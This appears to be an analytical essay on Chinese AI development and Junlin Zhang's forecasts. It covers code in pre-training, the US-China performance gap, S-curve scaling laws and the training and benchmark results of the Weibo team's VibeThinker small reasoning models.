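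Models may benefit from features of code that are not specific to programming. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* reports the results of fine-tuning models from five families, at eight sizes, on altered code. Some versions had their spacing removed or their comments shuffled, and in others a language model had rewritten the program as pseudocode or a flowchart. Damaging the structure of the code generally did more harm than changing its meaning, and pseudocode could work as well as real code. These results support the idea that models benefit from seeing orderly procedures, but pre-training might work differently from fine-tuning.

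Code in pre-training cannot explain all the gains of the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, on DeepSeek-V3, so both models share the same pre-training code. R1's better reasoning must therefore come from its later training. *LLMs4All* (2025) gives the two models the same parameter counts and identifies R1's emphasis on reinforcement learning as its defining feature.

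Code has a second role in that later training, because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. Lin names code alongside mathematics as a field that supplies this kind of feedback. The model learns from succeeding or failing at a task rather than from predicting existing code. To fully separate the effect of code in pre-training from the effect of reinforcement learning, a laboratory would need four models, one for each combination of using or omitting the two. Comparing V3 with R1 covers only the two combinations that include code in pre-training.

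The claim that code is a source of reasoning ability is therefore partly right. Code in pre-training helps with some kinds of reasoning, especially structured reasoning, though it sometimes makes models worse at other tasks. But it is not the source of most of the ability of recent reasoning models.

### How far ahead OpenAI was

No independent account records a figure from Zhang, in months or years, for OpenAI's lead over Google or Chinese teams. Any single figure for Google would have been misleading, because when ChatGPT appeared Google was behind in turning research into a chatbot the public could use, but not obviously behind in the research itself. In April 2022 it had described PaLM, a model trained with about eight times the computation of GPT-3.

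Estimates of how far China lagged varied widely. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who co-wrote the GovAI review, estimated that the first Chinese models to match GPT-3 on various benchmarks came one and a half to two years after its release (*What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, interview, June 2023). *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say* (Liu, 2023) reported a lag of one to two generations. An expert cited in *How quickly are China’s ChatGPT-style services catching up with Microsoft-backed OpenAI?* (Jiang) said two to three years. In 2024 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, still thought China was at least two years behind (Fortune, 2024).

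Ding's is the most useful because he said what he was timing. Applying roughly the same method to later models shows how fast the gap closed:

| American model | Chinese model of similar performance | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Several | 18 to 24 months (Ding) |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 7 months |
| o1, first previewed September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

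These gaps are between release dates, and a laboratory may hold a finished model back for months. They also rest on benchmarks, which cover only part of what users want. Even so, a two-year lag was a fair description of the GPT-3 period but not of later years.

Zhang predicted in his answer about GPT-4 that Chinese teams might soon reach 60 to 70% of ChatGPT's performance, but he was unsure whether they would match it in the long term. He did not say how the percentage would be measured or give a date. Chinese teams have since gone well past the ChatGPT of early 2023, but his uncertainty was justified if he meant parity with OpenAI's latest models.

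People close to the Chinese industry were still cautious in January 2026. The Decoder reported that Lin, speaking at a summit in Beijing, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, thought the gap might be widening.

Five months later, Zhipu's own GLM-5.2 helped to narrow China's AI gap with the US. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. GLM-5.2 had reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. The newspaper is state-owned and has a reason to favour a small number, but its figure continues the trend.

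In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The October figure doesn't contradict this, because how many months a percentage gap represents depends on how fast the best score is rising. A model six points behind is three months behind if the best score rises by two points a month, but a year behind if progress slows to half a point a month.

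### Distillation and chips

Ahmed's reasons included American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In 2023 Zhang had described an early case of distillation, Stanford's Alpaca. Researchers made it by training a small open model from Meta on instruction data generated through OpenAI's paid service, for a few hundred dollars and with no human labelling. Zhang presented this as a promising way to build something like ChatGPT cheaply.

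Sources disagree about how much distillation explains Chinese laboratories' progress. Ahmed's warning that a crackdown could set them back implies that distillation has helped them keep up. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts, cited in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, instead emphasise that Chinese companies take a leaner, more efficient approach than American ones, perhaps with some loss of performance.

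The technical record suggests that efficiency deserves a large share of the credit. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can save a follower a great deal of time and money, but it does not supply an efficient architecture, and DeepSeek developed its fine-grained experts itself. Distillation also does not easily explain a first place in agentic coding, although a distilled model can overtake its teacher in one area with further training. Zhang was partly right to expect that OpenAI's secrecy would soon force Chinese teams to innovate independently. They did innovate, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe how models with openly published weights soon became central in China. But OpenAI's secrecy about its methods did not stop others from learning from its models' answers.

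The effect of chips is harder to judge. Computing power was already scarce in China before the export controls of October 2022. In 2021, Alibaba cut the planned training of its PLUG model from 120 days to 35. At the January summit, executives estimated that American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times the size of China's. Yet the performance gap shrank while the controls were in force, so the controls alone cannot explain its size.

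Part of the reason is that Nvidia was able to design a chip that complied with the 2022 rules, the H800, which DeepSeek used. Chinese researchers still see chips as a serious obstacle. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful at the summit than Lin and thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. But according to The Decoder, he too raised China's lack of advanced chipmaking.

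## His later forecasts on scaling, and his team's small models

In an article from early 2025, Zhang asked how long extra computation will keep improving models, a practical question for a laboratory short of chips. His team at Sina Weibo then tested how much a very small model can do, in two papers. An essay on why predicting the next token can produce intelligence covers the underlying theory, but its link to Zhang is weaker.

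### Compression and the octopus

DataFunTalk's *Why GPT Can Exhibit Intelligence Through Next‑Token Prediction* summarises that essay without naming its author or giving a date. The essay discusses GPT-4, so it dates from March 2023 or later. On this evidence, its argument can't count towards Zhang's record.

It opens with the "octopus test", a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts it and answers both castaways itself. They may not notice. But the octopus has never seen anyone connect the signal for "coconut" with a coconut, and may not know that the signals mean anything. Sceptics think GPT-4 is in the same position.

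The essay's answer is that predicting tokens is a form of lossless compression. Arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to encode tokens as bits, and a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. "Sugar" takes 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 6.6 bits at 0.01. Adding up these bits over a text gives the training loss in other units, so a model with lower loss compresses better.

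Good compression can require finding a rule. The 78,498 prime numbers below one million take about 540,000 characters to write out, but a program of a few lines can print them. Only someone who knows what a prime is can write that program. By this argument, a model that compresses text very well must have found some of the rules that produced it.

The argument is weak because many regularities in text are shallow, and a model can shorten its code considerably by learning stock phrases. The essay therefore also relies on research into what happens inside models. When a model recalls a fact, attention gathers information about the subject, feed-forward layers add to it, and a final step extracts the answer. Larger models have more elaborate pathways. These findings are evidence against pure phrase-matching, but Bender and Koller's objection concerns what the symbols refer to, and the octopus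 in their thought experiment could have well-organised circuits without knowing that.

Li Guojie, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reports a stronger claim in *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology* (2025). He writes that the information theorist Li Ming thinks a perfect compressor would probably be AGI. Such a compressor would shrink data to its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general procedure can compute that length, so the claim describes an ideal and doesn't predict how close language models will come to it.

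### One curve after another

The article of early 2025 is easier to attribute. Li Wei says his friend Zhang wrote it, and translates its title as "Looking at the Future of Scaling Laws through DeepSeek R1". Li was discussing it by 14 February, less than four weeks after R1 came out. According to Li Wei, Zhang observes that since OpenAI's o1, people have recognised scaling laws for reinforcement learning and for computation at answer time, in addition to the one for pre-training. In *The Three-Stage Scaling Laws Large Language Models* of 3 March, Li Wei (立委, 2025) called Zhang one of the earliest advocates in China of three "S-curves".

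An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Architect, in *Can S‑Curve Theory Explain the Limits of Large‑Model Scaling Laws?*, summarises an article that closely matches Li Wei's description, though it doesn't name the writer. It gives the curve for each stage as

P(C) = Pₘₐₓ / (1 + e^(−K(C − C₀)))

P is performance, C is computation, C₀ is the midpoint and K sets the steepness. If K is 1, moving from C₀ to C₀ + 1 raises performance from 50% to 73% of its maximum. Moving from C₀ + 2 to C₀ + 3 raises it only from 88% to 95%.

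Li Wei also quotes a "Professor Bai", who explains in a summary of the article why returns diminish. Ordinary text is dense with information about language, so models learn language early. It contains less common sense, which takes more computation to learn. It contains even less logical reasoning, and past some point it makes more sense to generate suitable problems and use reinforcement learning than to extract more from natural text. Bai's three phases correspond to kinds of knowledge, whereas the curves Li Wei attributes to Zhang correspond to stages of building and running a model. Architect's summary includes both, with the kinds of knowledge as separate curves within pre-training.

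That summary also wrongly states that a sum of S-curves is itself an S-curve. Two S-curves with distant midpoints add up to a staircase, with a flat stretch between the rises. The theory requires that staircase shape, since one source of progress is supposed to take over as another levels off.

The idea's main weakness as a forecast is that it can fit almost any history, because any slowdown can be explained as a curve levelling off and any speedup as a new curve beginning. It can be tested only if someone says which curve will flatten and when, and neither Li Wei nor Architect reports a date.

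Li Wei doubted that there were three curves. He thought reinforcement learning and computation at answer time probably shared one, because training fixes how long a model such as R1 reasons, and users can't get a better answer by making it think longer. He also expected users' impatience to limit long reasoning. He thought models were far from showing that they could solve problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, even with a week of computation.

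Li Wei reports that he put the point about control to Zhang, who agreed that this was the situation at the time. Both overlooked OpenAI's o3-mini, which since January had let developers choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. Li Wei softened his view after trying OpenAI's "deep research" feature, which worked on a question for up to ten minutes instead of one or two. He became less optimistic about pre-training, however. In February he had thought its scaling had considerable staying power, but in March he wrote that it appeared to have plateaued.

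### The sceptical case, and what later models showed

In *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* ("Thoughts on the DeepSeek triggered path of AI development"), Li Guojie (李国杰, 2025) objects that steady gains in performance have required exponential growth in inputs. By his figures, GPT-4 has about 10 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and took nearly 70 times the computation. He says no input can grow exponentially for long, and compares large models to airliners and computer chips, whose speeds stopped rising when the returns no longer justified the effort.

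The fitted formulas support his arithmetic. If both exponents are 0.3, as in the earlier illustration, 70 times the computation, split equally between parameters and data, removes a little under half of the avoidable error. Removing the same share of the remaining avoidable error takes another 70-fold increase.

Li Guojie was more careful about whether scaling had already ended. He took the long delay of GPT-5 as a possible sign that scaling was bringing smaller gains, but saw no basis for declaring it finished. In his January article he compared it to Moore's law, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which companies kept extending after people had announced its end. So he and Zhang both expected diminishing returns. Zhang's theory is about finding the next thing to scale, while Li put more emphasis on getting more from each unit of computation.

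Answer-time computation soon proved useful. *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, the first of the Weibo papers, lists two commercial models' scores, with and without extended reasoning, on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2025, without | AIME 2025, with | GPQA-Diamond, without | GPQA-Diamond, with |
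|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 33.9 | 69.2 | 81.0 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.6 | 72.0 | 71.1 | 82.8 |

Extended reasoning doubled Claude's mathematics score but slightly lowered its science score. This comparison doesn't show whether there are three scaling curves or two, because developers also train models to use the extra reasoning.

DeepSeek's models are useful for tracking progress in later training because their total parameter count stayed at 671 billion. *VibeThinker-3B*, the second Weibo paper (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives AIME 2025 scores of 87.5 for the May 2025 version of R1 and 93.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December. The January version of R1 had scored 70.0. The second gain is a third the size of the first, but this may not be the top of an S-curve in ability, because any percentage score must level off as it nears 100. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set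 of 400 olympiad-level problems with more room at the top, the score rose from 60.8 to 78.3 between May and December.

Evidence on pre-training is less direct, because labs change several things at once. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 60% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3. Without extended reasoning, it scored 49.5 on AIME 2025, against 46.7 for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, and 75.1 against 68.4 on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are modest, and the two companies used different data. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but its scores can't be used to separate the effect of pre-training from that of later training stages.

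Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the Latent.Space podcast that he didn't think pre-training was dead, because engineering or new research had always overcome each obstacle. He has a commercial interest in that answer. Lu (2026), a more neutral source, finds in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that scaling laws keep recurring across model families and make progress predictable, "albeit at a declining rate".

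Zhang was right that two further stages had become worth scaling. The expectation of diminishing returns from pre-training, which the older formulas already implied, was also correct. The evidence does not show that pre-training has reached a ceiling. Li Wei is still right that extreme cases, such as a week of computation on one famous problem, are weak evidence about a general scaling law.

### How the team trained VibeThinker

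Both Weibo papers list Junlin Zhang as last author and, with Sen Xu, as a contact, but neither lists each person's contributions. *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, dated 7 November 2025, presents VibeThinker-1.5B, a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters. The paper challenges what it calls the consensus that small models can't reason well.

The team started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba had pre-trained mostly on mathematics. Training then had two stages, which the paper calls "spectrum" and "signal".

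In the spectrum stage, the model learned from worked solutions. The team saved copies of the model at intervals and tested them in algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics. For each field, they kept the copy with the highest Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is right. They then averaged the parameters of the four chosen copies.

When two models are equally accurate on average, Pass@K is higher for the one whose answers vary more between attempts. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. With eight attempts at each problem, the first still solves only half of them, but the second solves 99.6%. The second has more to gain from reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it.

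In the signal stage, the model tried each problem several times and earned a reward for each correct answer. The team gave most weight to problems that it solved about half the time, using

w = exp(−λ · D(p))

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, D(p) measures how far p is from 0.5, and λ sets how sharply the weight falls. If λ is 2, a problem with p = 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one with p = 0.9 or 0.1 has a weight of 0.48.

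This took about 3,900 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $7,800 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The paper puts the equivalent stages of DeepSeek-R1 at $294,000. The paper's abstract calls $7,800 the "total training cost", but the figure leaves out Alibaba's pre-training.

Xu and colleagues published the successor, VibeThinker-3B, on 15 June 2026 and did not report its training cost. They started from a different Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and had stronger "teacher" models write several solutions to each problem. They applied reinforcement learning to mathematics, then code, then science. To make the model's answers shorter, they shifted reward from longer correct answers to shorter ones. For example, the rewards for two correct answers of 10,000 and 20,000 tokens become 1.2 and 0.8. Finally, they trained the model on its own best solutions and trained it to follow instructions.

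The smaller model did better when the team limited the length of its reasoning at first and relaxed the limit later. But an early limit damaged the larger model's long reasoning, and the damage was hard to undo. The team suspects that the larger model's better training data had left fewer bad patterns for the limit to remove.

### What the scores show

HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

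| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | VibeThinker-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.0 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.6 | 50.4 | 41.7 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 0.0 | 51.1 | not given | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 16.4 | 46.7 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 82.4 |

The first paper stresses that VibeThinker-1.5B beat R1, a model over 400 times its size. That ratio counts all of R1's parameters, but R1 uses only 37 billion of them for each token, about 25 times VibeThinker's total. R1 also scored higher on an older version of LiveCodeBench, 65.9 to 55.9.

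Leaked test questions could inflate such scores. In the first paper, the team points out that Alibaba released the starting model in September 2024, before the 2025 competitions took place. The starting model therefore couldn't have been trained on those questions, but the data Weibo added later could have included them. For that data, the team relied on removing any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with the tests. The second paper describes a better check, in which the team tried VibeThinker-3B on 32 problems from programming contests that the website LeetCode held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. With four attempts at each problem, the model passed 123 times out of 128, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Contest problems are short and self-contained, so these results are weak evidence of how the model would perform on large software projects.

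VibeThinker-3B also improves when it uses more computation to answer a question. In what Xu and colleagues call claim-level reliability assessment, the model solves a problem 32 times, then picks out five key claims from each solution and checks them. Each solution's vote for its answer is weighted by the share of claims that passed, raised to the fifth power, so one failed claim out of five cuts the weight from 1 to 0.33. The procedure removed 57% of the model's errors on HMMT but only 9% on GPQA-Diamond, where rechecking the logic can't supply a missing fact.

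The first paper says that its model is not meant for practical deployment, and the second says that a 3-billion-parameter model has not matched leading systems in general ability. Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning on checkable problems compresses into a small core, whereas broad knowledge needs many parameters. This resembles the compression argument about primes, since a short program can replace the list of primes but not a telephone directory.

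Some results in their own comparison table don't fully fit the knowledge half of that hypothesis. Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scored 76.2 on GPQA-Diamond, higher than both VibeThinker-3B and the January 2025 version of R1. MiniMax M2.7, with 229 billion parameters, scored 87.0, while DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion, scored 82.4. Some of VibeThinker's gap must therefore come from its training data, not only its size. GPQA-Diamond also tests knowledge and reasoning together, so it is an imperfect measure of either.

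Two forecasts in the November 2025 paper can be checked against the later model. The first, that a starting model with more exposure to code would close much of the gap in programming, proved correct. The second, that better methods would overcome the gap in general knowledge, has proved partly correct, since the distance to the best GPQA-Diamond score in each paper's tables fell from 36 points to 22. By June 2026, however, the team was treating broad knowledge as something that large models are naturally better at.

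### Whether small models count against scaling

The first paper concludes that its results call for a re-evaluation of "Scaling Law assumptions". The results refute the idea that strong mathematical reasoning needs hundreds of billions of parameters, but they are much weaker evidence against scaling in general, because both models depended on large-scale work done elsewhere. Alibaba paid for the pre-training, and stronger models wrote many of the solutions from which VibeThinker-3B learned. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* attributes its weaker programming results to a lack of code in the starting model's pre-training, which is an argument for more and better pre-training.

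The gains also came from the two stages that Zhang had said were worth scaling. VibeThinker has few parameters, but it used long reinforcement learning and writes long answers. *Kinetics* (2025), however, argues that earlier work overestimated small models because it counted arithmetic and ignored repeated reads from memory, which increase as a model's reasoning gets longer. It concludes that when those reads are counted, extra computation at answer time is better used on models above a certain size.

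This approach is also best suited to problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Legal advice and historical judgement can't be checked this way. Even in mathematics, the two papers can't show how much size matters, because the team doubled the parameters between the first and second but also changed the starting model, the data and the training stages. To measure the effect of size, the team would have to use the same training recipe on starting models of several sizes from the same family.
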